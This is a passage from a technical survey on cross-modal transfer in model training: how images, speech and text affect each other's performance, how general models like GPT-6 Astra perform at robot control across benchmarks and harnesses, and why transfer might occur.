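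A correct answer doesn't always mean correct reasoning. The researchers examined the explanations that models of both kinds gave for eight problems. Of 27 correct answers, 13 had a consistent derivation and nine contained a serious error. In one answer, the model got a direction wrong and named several objects in the wrong places, but still arrived at the right destination.

### What images cost in text performance

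Padding can be used to measure what pictures add to a fixed set of documents, but developers also need to know how much computation training on those documents takes. In their July study, Wu and colleagues estimated how much more total computation a model needs to match a text-only model's text loss when part of its training is multimodal.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Computation added by those tokens | Extra computation needed to match text-only loss |
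|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The last two columns would be equal if the multimodal data had no effect on text prediction. For the richest mixture, the fitted curves imply that the model needs 0.899 times as much computation on text as a text-only model. The multimodal tokens multiply the total by 1.3, and 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169, which gives the 16.9% increase. Better text prediction therefore offsets a little under half of the added computation.

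In the padding experiment, blank images left the loss on ordinary text unchanged, so this benefit probably comes from the words in the multimodal documents or from the additional training, not from the pictures. The estimates assume that the developer can choose the best model size for each mixture, so a particular model may not recover its text loss with 16.9% more computation.

With text held at 250 billion tokens, the models' average scores on 16 language tests were about the same for every mixture of text and images. A developer with a fixed supply of text and money for extra training can therefore add images with little risk to language performance. If the computing budget is fixed, though, adding images leaves less computation for text.

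Different kinds of multimodal data affect text performance differently. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that received another 520 billion multimodal tokens. Of these mixtures, the one with video and no accompanying text had the best text perplexity on ordinary web pages, slightly better than text alone, and the one with captioned web images had the worst. On a second, less typical collection of writing, the mixtures ranked in the same order, but all did somewhat worse relative to text alone.

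They suspect that the language of the captions does more harm than the images. To test this, they used a separate model to turn samples of web text and three caption collections into vectors, then measured the distance between the collections. The original web captions were closest to ordinary text, at 0.196, followed by stock-photo captions at 0.215 and captions rewritten by an AI model at 0.286. The two more distant collections worsened text perplexity more. Three collections are a small sample, but together with the video result they make a good case that unusual language does more harm than images do.

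This seems to conflict with the partial benefit found in the July study, possibly because the training documents differed. Wu and colleagues' multimodal data included long illustrated texts, which resemble ordinary writing, while Tong and colleagues left such documents out and used short captions.

### Scientific pages as pictures

Most experiments add images to text. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead made two versions of a large collection of scientific PDFs, one with the pages converted to text and one with the pages kept as pictures. The text came to about 80 billion tokens and the pictures to about 20 billion, because a picture token can cover several words and the software dropped blank areas of the page.

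The researchers used each version to continue training four existing models, always mixed with the same 100 billion tokens of other text. For the pictures, a frozen image encoder turned each page into a sequence of feature vectors, and the model learned to pick out the next vector from the others in the batch. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way. The table shows the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, posed as text.

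| Model | Before | After parsed text | After page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (text and images) | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (text and images) | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen 3 (text only) | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

Page images beat parsed text by two to three points on every model, and also did better on the three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, by between 0.4 and 4.8 points. More data can't be the reason, since the documents were the same and the picture version used a quarter as many tokens. (The token count leaves out the work of the image encoder.)

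A page image contains both pictures and words, so this experiment, unlike the padding one, doesn't separate their effects. The gain could come from diagrams and layout that only an image preserves, or from equations and tables that the conversion to text garbled. Parsed text slightly lowered the two Qwen models' GPQA scores, so it was not a strong baseline for them. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage was largest on test questions with dense figures, equations and tables, and disappeared on questions that were mostly text, which fits either explanation.

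The result applies to models that had already learned language from text, and to a type of document whose layout carries a lot of meaning. Zhang and colleagues say it remains open whether the method would work with ordinary photographs or video.

### From text to images

Text has a clearer effect on images than images have on text. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of captioned images. For any fixed number of image tokens, adding text lowered the image loss and made the generated pictures match their prompts better. Adding images to a fixed amount of text barely changed text perplexity, which improved slightly on web pages and worsened slightly on less typical writing.

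This is probably because an image generator works from a written prompt, so a model that understands the prompt better will draw a better picture. The models given more text also trained for longer, so this experiment alone can't show that adding text helps more than the same amount of extra training on images.

Tong and colleagues compared joint models with single-modality models using the same amount of computation, 10²¹ operations. The prompt score measures how well pictures match long descriptions, and FID measures their statistical distance from real photographs.

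| Network and test | Joint model | Single-modality model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: text perplexity (lower is better) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Dense: prompt score (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.598 |
| Dense: FID (lower is better) | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| Mixture of experts: text perplexity (lower is better) | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Mixture of experts: FID (lower is better) | 39.2 | 39.8 |

In the dense network, joint training improved both image measures by 4 to 5% and text performance slightly. In the mixture of experts, images benefited less and text performance got slightly worse. That small decline agrees with the estimate by Wu and colleagues, who also used mixtures of experts. Both networks used SigLIP 2 to encode images, and its earlier training on captions may make images easier to combine with text.

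Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), however, concluded in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* that text and images interfere with each other. They trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch on text, images and audio, in 268 runs with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Their models predict images as discrete codes, while Tong and colleagues' models use continuous features and flow matching. That difference may explain the disagreement, since Zhou and colleagues found that discrete image tokens worsened text perplexity more than continuous ones did.

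### General data and specialised skills

Tong and colleagues tested whether a model that needs a particular visual skill should train mainly on examples of that skill. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All of the mixed models answered more accurately than the model trained only on questions, although it had five times as many of them.

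Even plain text helped, which looks like transfer from language to vision. But the result also shows that the last 80 billion tokens of narrow data added little, and varied data of almost any kind might have helped more.

They got a similar result for navigation. The model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, and generates the view that should follow. To plan a route, software samples 120 series of movements, has the model generate the views along each one, and keeps those that end closest to a picture of the goal. The planned routes were more accurate after training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general data than after training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone, and the general data that helped most was video without text.

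The researchers then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. About 1%, or 2 billion tokens, was enough for competitive results, and larger shares added almost nothing. The model can apparently learn most of what it needs to predict the next view, such as how a scene shifts when the camera turns, from ordinary video, so it needs navigation data mainly to learn what the written movements stand for.

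### Do the data have to come in pairs?

Video helps with vision and doesn't harm text, but in Tong and colleagues' experiments, models still needed pairs of images and text to become good at generating pictures or answering questions about them. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) used small classifiers to study why. They kept the amount of data in each modality fixed and varied only how much of it came in pairs.

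In their clearest experiment, the input is a row of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken ones, and the network has to output four digits:

1. the first digit in the image
2. the second digit in the recording
3. the third digit, which is the same in both
4. the last digit of the sum of the fourth pair, so that a written 7 and a spoken 8 give 5

A network can learn the first three answers from images and recordings that aren't paired. The fourth, the sum, requires both the written digit and the spoken one. Adding unpaired data never improved the network's answers for the sum. Adding paired data did, but only once the network had about 2,900 different pairs and had processed about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. Below that, its answers were no better than guessing.

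A larger pretrained network showed a similar threshold on a test in which a sentence compares two photographs. It needed a median of about 2,550 pairs to do better than chance, though the number varied widely between runs.

Pairs also made unpaired data more useful. In a third experiment, on questions about images, 124,000 unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 when the network had 128 pairs and by 1.20 when it had 4,000. Mixing pairs with unpaired data throughout training worked best. When all the pairs came first, the digit network learned to add and then lost the ability.

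These networks are tiny compared with a language model and choose among fixed answers instead of generating text or pictures, so the thresholds won't carry over, but the principle probably will. A model can't learn which words go with which picture from separate text and images, however much of each it is trained on. Developers therefore can't simply drop captions to protect text performance. Ma and Narayanan's results suggest using enough pairs to connect the modalities and filling the rest of the budget with plentiful unpaired data.

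### Speech needs text more than text needs speech

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Cuervo and Marxer estimated that the grammar and comprehension of models trained on speech alone improve with computation up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than those of text models. Speech at 25 tokens a second takes about seven times as many tokens as its transcript, which explains part of the difference, but most of it must have other causes. Voices, accents and background noise also vary in ways unrelated to the words.

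Maimon and colleagues questioned this bleak forecast in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025). They took trained text models and continued training them on sequences that switch between speech and text, so that a sentence might begin as sound and end as text. The model then has to connect the two to predict what comes next. Across several dozen models, this approach used computation much more efficiently than training on speech alone. The best allocation of computation also changed, with notably more going to model size than to additional speech tokens.

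Text therefore replaced much of the enormous amount of speech data that training would otherwise have required. Similarly, adding a stream of text tokens to Moshi tripled its accuracy on spoken questions. But these gains combine the benefit of knowledge stored in a model from earlier training on text with the benefit of using text during the training on speech.

Khandelwal and colleagues mostly trained from scratch, so their results bear more directly on what happens during training. They estimated transfer in each direction by asking how many tokens of one modality the training is effectively worth when others are present:

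$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_m \exp\Big(\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k \to m}\, h_k\Big)$$

Here $D_m$ is the number of tokens of modality $m$, $h_k$ is the share of all tokens that come from modality $k$, and $v_{k \to m}$ is positive if $k$ helps $m$ and negative if it interferes. For example, if $v$ from images to audio were −2 and images made up 30% of the data, a billion audio tokens would be worth $e^{-0.6}$ billion, or about 0.55 billion. The full model has a separate term for competition over the network's parameters.

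Images interfered strongly with audio, while audio had a negligible effect on text and images. Adding audio to a model that already handles text and images therefore does little harm to either, but a model that also has to learn images will learn audio less well. Khandelwal and colleagues did not start from a text model, but like Maimon and colleagues they found that audio benefits more from a larger model than from more audio tokens.

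Repeating a small collection of recordings helps a model less than adding new ones. Khandelwal and colleagues found that models gain almost nothing from audio and images after about two passes through the same data. Five passes through 5 billion tokens gave worse results than training on roughly 15 billion different tokens.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested their formula on three runs not used to fit it. It predicted most of the losses to within 2.6%, but it failed when they continued training a text-only model on 10 billion tokens of text and 20 billion each of images and audio. The model's text loss rose sharply and did not settle. With 40 billion tokens of text and 5 billion each of images and audio, the text loss behaved as predicted. Adding speech and images to a trained language model seems safe for its text ability only if text remains a large part of the mixture.

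Even with this help from text, models have reasoned much worse in speech than in writing. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) turned established written tests into spoken ones. The best text models averaged about 54%, and the best voice systems about 11%. On competition mathematics, a leading text model scored 74.8% and its voice counterpart 6.1%. These were complete products that also differ in size and in how quickly they have to reply, so spoken input is not the only possible cause. But such a wide gap suggests that models could not yet use much of what they learn from text in spoken conversation.

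## Does training on text and images help control robots?

Training on text and images helps a robot recognise objects, follow unfamiliar instructions and decide what to do next, but it helps much less with the movements themselves. Controlled experiments support the claims that knowledge from the web improves a robot model and that recordings of one robot body, or embodiment, help to control another. Researchers also claim that a general-purpose model can control a robot directly, but the evidence comes mainly from studies of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra did better than specialised robot models in many of these studies, but OpenAI has not published what data it trained the model on.

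### Web knowledge and unfamiliar objects

In 2023, Google used RT-2 to test whether training on text and images helps a model control robots. It built RT-2 by taking vision-language models of 5 to 55 billion parameters and training them further on about 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Google compared RT-2 with RT-1, which was trained on robot demonstrations but did not start from a vision-language model. In about 6,000 trials, the two did about equally well on tasks from the demonstrations, but with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%.

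Other instructions, such as moving a banana to the number 3, required knowledge that the demonstrations didn't contain. The best version of RT-2 succeeded on these more than three times as often as RT-1. The main cause was probably RT-2's web knowledge rather than its much larger size, because its 5-billion-parameter version did very badly when trained from scratch on robot data alone.

The RT-2 paper also reports that the robot learned no new motions from the web. It could apply the movements in its demonstrations to new objects and instructions, but training on text about folding, for example, didn't help it fold if nobody had demonstrated the motion. The largest version was slow, producing only one to three commands a second.

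A more recent experiment kept the motor skills fixed and changed only the general model. *Harness VLA* (2026) uses a language model to plan a task and call on a trained robot policy, with frozen weights, to carry out parts of it. On simulated kitchen tasks, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra as the planner raised success only on new combinations of steps, from 13.8% to 42.5%. Success fell from 61.3% to 43.8% on familiar combinations and from 92.2% to 87.8% on simple tasks that the policy had trained on.

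This transfer can also be lost. Driess and colleagues found that training on robot movements can damage a vision-language model's ability to follow instructions unless the developers protect that ability.

### Data from other robots and from people

Open X-Embodiment tested whether robots can learn from each other's data. Researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot and trained RT-1-X, a version of RT-1, on the data from nine robot arms. At laboratories with little data of their own, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the method each laboratory had developed for its robot. Where a robot already had a large dataset, RT-1-X did no better than the same network trained only on that robot's data. The much larger RT-2-X did benefit from the pooled data, so RT-1-X was probably too small to make full use of it.

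The clearest evidence came from a test in which Google's robot attempted tasks that appeared only in another arm's recordings. RT-2, trained without the pooled data, succeeded 27.3% of the time, while RT-2-X, trained with it, succeeded 75.8% of the time. RT-2-X's success rate dropped to 42.8% when the other arm's recordings were removed from its training data, so a large part of the improvement came from those recordings, not just from having more data.

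Google's robot still had plenty of its own training data. LAP, which Zha and colleagues trained with movements described in words, often succeeded even on arms absent from its training data. The skill may have carried over because such descriptions mean the same thing on any arm, whatever its joints.

Video of people can also help train robots. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported training its π0.5 model on both robot data and video of people doing tasks, using the tracked positions of their hands as actions. Some objects, rooms and sorting rules appeared only in the human video. Adding the video roughly doubled the robot's scores in those situations if the model had already trained on data from many robots, tasks and places, but hardly helped if it had little such training. Transfer between bodies seems to depend on the model having learned what different bodies have in common.

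### How a general model controls a robot

Until 2026, language models mostly planned tasks and left the movements to a robot policy. GPT-6 Astra can specify the movements itself. It does so through a harness, the software that passes information between a model and a robot. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, describe the official harness for RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots:

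1. The harness sends Astra three camera images and the measured position of each arm.
2. Astra writes a target for one or both hands, consisting of a position, an orientation and how far to open the gripper.
3. Conventional planning software, with no learned parts, calculates how the joints should move to reach the target.
4. The simulator carries out the movement, and the harness reports how far the hand ended up from the target.

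The commands are ordinary numbers written as text, so the model needs no action tokens. Astra repeats this cycle until it finishes the task, gives up or reaches a limit on the robot's total movement.

The RoboDojo benchmark sorts its tasks into five groups: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open-ended tasks. The official evaluation runs each task 50 times. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 22.5% of episodes in its first evaluation, enough for first place. On the precision tasks, Astra succeeded in only 4.0% of episodes, while the specialised model DM0.5 succeeded in 16.75%.

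Astra did much better on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks for a single arm. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% success, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. In Nvidia's study of the same tasks, *Astranomy*, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the arm directly and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept track of earlier steps and supplied tools, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). Vague instructions gave about the same results as precise ones. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that the best specialised model in the comparison reached 51.0%.

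Astra does even better on tasks that depend on memory. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested it on 16 simulated tasks that require skills such as counting events or keeping track of hidden objects. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes, or 92.1%. The best trained policy on the public ranking had reached 60.8%, and people using a simpler interface had reached 90.5%.

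### Six kinds of robot task

The broadest study is *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, from the robotics company Galbot (Galbot Team, September 2026). It tested Astra on six kinds of task: grippers, robotic hands, mobile robots, navigation, walking and whole-body humanoid tasks. In some tests Astra worked alone, and in others π0.5 proposed movements that Astra could accept or replace with its own. The table shows the main results for the first four kinds of task.

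| Test, in simulation | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | Best specialised model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms: 10 RoboDojo tasks | 26% | 48% | – |
| One arm: 10 RoboLab tasks | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| Robotic hands: 10 tasks, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |
| Mobile robot: 15 kitchen tasks | 33.3% | 38.7% | 22.7% |
| Navigation: following a described route (RxR) | 92% | – | 72% |
| Navigation: finding a type of object (HM3D) | 82% | – | 66% |

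On the RoboDojo tasks, published results for π0.5 alone work out at 15.7%. Each system made only 50 to 75 attempts in each row, but several of the differences are far too large to be chance.

Astra's advantage was largest on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction or a scene. Navigation tests this understanding most directly, because the model only has to choose between small forward steps and turns. But Astra often took long detours when it had to search for an object.

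The same contrast appears within RoboDojo. Astra alone scored 60 out of 100 on sorting objects according to a spoken-style instruction, while the five specialised models scored between 0.5 and 2. Astra scored 12 on building a tower, while the specialised models scored between 38 and 83. With π0.5's help, Astra's tower score rose to 64, but its sorting score fell to 38. About 86% of the combined system's movements came unchanged from π0.5.

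The kitchen tasks separate old skills from new ones. Each figure below comes from 25 attempts.

| Kitchen tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks that π0.5 had trained on | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Longer tasks that π0.5 had trained on | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Longer tasks new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

π0.5 was better at simple tasks it had practised and almost useless at new combinations. Astra alone was best at the new combinations, and adding π0.5 made it worse. A learned policy is evidently only worth consulting when its training fits the task.

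In the humanoid tests, Astra chose where and how the robot should move while trained controllers kept it balanced. It outscored the best of three published methods on 13 of 30 tasks. In these tests it also received exact information about the simulated world, which a real robot would not have, so these results are weaker evidence than the navigation results.

### Where fine contact fails

Holding an object is easier for Astra than moving it within the hand. The Galbot Team tested this with simulated robotic hands that started with a block in their grip and had to rotate it steadily. Neither Astra nor a controller trained for that task dropped the block in five runs, but the trained controller kept it at the correct angle 63.5% of the time and Astra only 4.4%. To turn an object, some fingers have to let go and take a new hold while the others support it, and Astra mostly kept its fingers where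 they were. In one run of another task, Astra also misjudged the result, declaring that an egg was standing upright when it was lying on its side.

Astra did even worse at making a humanoid robot walk. It had to specify the posture and velocity of the robot's whole body 50 times for each second of movement, and a trained controller then tried to follow those targets. On one obstacle course, Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts, even with notes from earlier attempts and, for the last one, an example of walking. A specialised planner reached the goal in 13 seconds.

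These tasks might still have been hard to understand as well as to perform. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, therefore designed a test with simple instructions but difficult geometry, in which a robot has to align objects exactly or move and turn them at the same time. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, an existing set of two-armed tasks. On real robots, its overall success rate was 40%. It reliably picked up objects and put them down, but failed completely at some tasks that required precise alignment.

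Other tests on real arms found the same pattern. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in one test Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20. In both tasks, the model has to identify an object and carry it to a destination. For the puzzle piece, it also has to get the position and angle right, because a small error leaves the piece on the rim of the recess.

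*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study with Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra had five attempts at the simplest test task, putting a square on a peg, and five at the hardest, sorting items into containers. In some attempts, Astra's input included ten recorded demonstrations.

| Task | Success without demonstrations | Success with demonstrations | Progress without | Progress with |
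|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on peg | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Sorting items | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Here 20% means one success in five attempts. Astra always identified the right objects, and when it knocked the peg out of place, it adjusted and continued. It had trouble choosing a grip that suited an object's shape and judging heights well enough to avoid collisions.

Macesanu and colleagues developed VICTR to choose useful demonstrations for π0.5. On eight tasks that π0.5 had not trained on, VICTR raised its success rate from 6.2% to 23.8%. Demonstrations helped Astra much less, possibly because it could already work out a plan but lacked the physical control to carry it out. But five attempts at each of two tasks are far too few to tell which system is better. The results for π0.5 also show that specialised models still do badly on unfamiliar tasks, even after training on the same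 robot.

The weakness varies between tests. In the memory study, Astra succeeded in 92% of attempts at a task that involved inserting a peg. Results depend on how tightly the objects have to fit, what information the model receives and how the robot carries out its commands.

### How much of the result is the harness?

Wang and colleagues suspected that much of Astra's apparent clumsiness on RoboDojo came from the official harness. They changed the harness step by step while keeping the model and the planning software the same. They tested each version on 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks. The costs are minimum estimates per episode.

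| Harness | Score out of 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official version, with only the latest images | 29.7 | – |
| All images from the episode kept | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Each movement stopped after about 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Finger positions and forces added | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Estimated distances added | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Code allowed, and no limit on decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

Stopping movements early gave Astra a new image before a bad movement could go far, and the precision score rose from 9.4 to 25.0. The complete set of changes brought it to 29.1. Each score comes from one run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the total improvement is large.

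A separate network estimated the distances from the camera images alone. Its estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, yet the number of times the gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16 in the 42 episodes reviewed. Knowing which object is nearer seems to be enough for many grasps. In the last step, Astra wrote short programs that calculated an object's position from its place in one or two camera images. In one episode, it used them to put three tubes in a rack, a task it had not finished on the same layout without code.

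A model can also control a robot by writing programs instead of giving individual commands. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), switching from direct control to code raised Astra's success rate from 86% to 100% at stacking blocks, from 36% to 98% at copying a sorting sequence, and from 0% to 66% at playing with a stacking toy. In Nvidia's ASPIRE, the model writes a control program, runs it, looks for the cause of any failure and tries again. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports 99% success with Astra on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro. In *Harness VLA*, Astra had reached 92.6% without this trial and error, but with a trained policy to call on.

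A robot score therefore measures the model together with its tools, its budget and any practice. Astra's four published results on RoboLab-120 range from 57.1% to 74.8%. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, giving Astra ten times the standard budget raised its score from 57.1% to 69.2%. All four results are above the best specialised model's 51.0%, so Astra's lead on those tasks doesn't depend on one favourable harness. But on RoboDojo's precision tasks, Astra appears either far behind DM0.5 or level with it, depending on the harness.

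Scores are harder to compare when systems have practised the test tasks, because a system may have learned those tasks rather than a general skill. Wang and colleagues therefore left out demonstrations and a library of practised skills, neither of which had clearly improved the score. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) instead includes practice in the test. Each model gets five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and is then scored in ten new scenes.

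### A world that waits

Most of these tests also pause the simulator while Astra computes its next command. In the Galbot Team's last walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The robot would have had to wait about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The specialised planner needed about 0.08 seconds per plan.

A block on a table stays still while a model computes the next action, so slow control can work on physical robots, but it can be impractical. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes a test in which putting pens in a holder took Astra four hours and cost $55. A model must respond faster when a robot is falling or a conveyor belt is moving. 机器之心 reports that when someone tried to have Astra control a four-legged robot 50 times a second, the model was too slow and the robot ran for only five seconds.

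Combining Astra with a faster policy doesn't necessarily solve this. On the ten RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot Team's combined system used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone, but still used 625 million tokens over 50 attempts because Astra had to review the movements π0.5 proposed. On the kitchen tasks, the combined system made more calls to the model than Astra did alone.

### Did the skill come from text and images?

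Wang and colleagues write that models such as Astra can control robots without any robot-specific training. The studies show only that the researchers didn't train Astra for their tests. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture or training data, and the data may have included robot recordings. 未尽研究 reports that OpenAI rebuilt a humanoid robot laboratory in early 2025 and gathered data there on a large scale.

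Astra's results show what a general model can do, but not how it learned to do it. Settling that question would require comparing two versions of the model, one trained with robot data and one without. RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment are older and their models are far weaker, but they are better evidence of transfer because their developers changed the training data and measured the effect.

Astra's strengths and weaknesses are consistent with transfer from text and images. It is strong at memory, spatial reasoning and following instructions, which it could have learned from data other than robot recordings, and weaker at controlling contact, which text and images rarely describe in detail. A model trained extensively on robot recordings might have a smaller gap between these abilities. This evidence is only indirect, because a modest amount of robot data could produce the same pattern.

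The gap is also closing quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models before long. Without information about how either model was trained, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the improvement came from better general abilities or from more robot data.

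### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Researchers disagree about where this leads. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it is "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicts that GPT-7 might solve the problem of robot intelligence outright in 2027, according to 数智前线. OpenAI has moved its robotics researchers into its main research team, which suggests it is betting on general models. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University interprets the move as a sign that the company considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

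Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra will not "just take over everything". It reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. Macesanu and colleagues also expect adaptation to the physical surroundings to remain important whichever model controls the robot, and they think specialised policies still have the advantage in physical execution.

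Many roboticists take a position between these two. At the robotics conference IROS in late September 2026, the largest group of attendees expected general and specialised models to divide the work, according to an investor's informal impression, reported in 未尽研究. By the same account, about a third thought language models would eventually solve everything, and the rest thought general models would never master the physical world.

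Dividing the work between a general model and a learned policy has the best support in the current results, at least for tasks that involve difficult contact. On robotic hands, Astra with π0.5 scored 61.6, well above either alone, although Astra supplied only 12% of the movements. But the RoboLab and kitchen results show that a learned policy can also hinder the general model, and a general model that becomes fast and precise enough would no longer need one. Another option, which Macesanu and colleagues suggest, is to use large models like Astra to train smaller ones that can run on the robot itself. A specialised model would still move the robot, but much of what it had learned would have come from a general one.

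## Why would learning from one modality help with another?

Researchers have three main explanations for cross-modal transfer. Training on text may build general operations, such as looking up and comparing distant tokens, that work on any sequence. Networks trained on different data may converge on similar representations because all the data come from the same world. Or text may already contain a lot of knowledge about how things look. All three have some experimental support, but only the first depends on both modalities using the same architecture.

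### Frozen language models

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model's layers are useful for data unrelated to language. They took GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and froze its attention and feed-forward layers, which do almost all of the computation. For each new task they trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and the normalisation settings, which together make up about 0.086% of the model. Information could pass between tokens only through attention layers that had been trained on text.

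The tasks included restoring hidden bits in a string, classifying small photographs, sorting proteins by shape, and ListOps, which involves evaluating nested expressions such as max(4, 3, min(2, 3)). Lu and colleagues reported that the frozen model did about as well as Transformers trained fully on each task. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the frozen model scored 72.1% and the fully trained one 70.3%. But the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained one only three, because larger fully trained models were unstable in training.

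Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks (*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, 2021). Lu and colleagues had almost always used a learning rate of 0.001. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for every network and ran each setting three times. They also fixed a bug in the ListOps software that had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets. The table shows accuracy at the best learning rate.

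| Network | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one grey pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully tuned, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully tuned, trained on text | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Freezing the layers clearly hurt performance on every task except the digits, where all the networks did well. The learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where fully tuned networks stop learning properly, and a lower rate would have reversed the original ranking.

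Training on text still helped, but less. Among frozen networks, those trained on text beat random ones on all four tasks. Among fully tuned networks, training on text added 5.8 points on the version of CIFAR-10 with one pixel per token, a little on the digits, and nothing clear on the other two. The CIFAR-10 gain was the largest, and that task has the longest sequence of the image tasks, at 1,024 tokens. An existing ability to connect distant tokens should help most there, but four tasks are too few to establish that pattern.

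Lu and colleagues tried to separate general operations from knowledge by training a network on random bit strings, which contain no facts about the world. They then froze the network and applied it to handwritten digits, where it scored 97.8%, compared with 91.7% for random weights. Most of this gain was probably an artefact of the learning rate, since Rothermel and colleagues got 98.0% from frozen random weights by tuning it. On CIFAR-10, training on bits added only 0.9 points.

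The operations also don't seem fully general. A frozen Vision Transformer trained on photographs did better than the frozen language model on CIFAR-10 (72.5% against 68.2% at the same size) but worse on proteins (7.5% against 12.7%). Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

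*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader explanation, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only from their shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network could work out the same world from either.

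The vectors of two networks can't be compared number by number, since they can have different lengths and each network chooses its own axes. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which items each network places close together. They take a collection of captioned images, run the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both. The score for item $i$ is the share of neighbours in common,

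$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

and the alignment of the two models is the average over all items. Here is an invented example with four captioned images and $k = 1$:

| Item | Nearest image | Nearest caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | Cat on a lawn | Cat on a lawn | 1 |
| Cat on a lawn | Dog on a lawn | Dog on a lawn | 1 |
| Bus in the snow | Polar bear in the snow | Polar bear in the snow | 1 |
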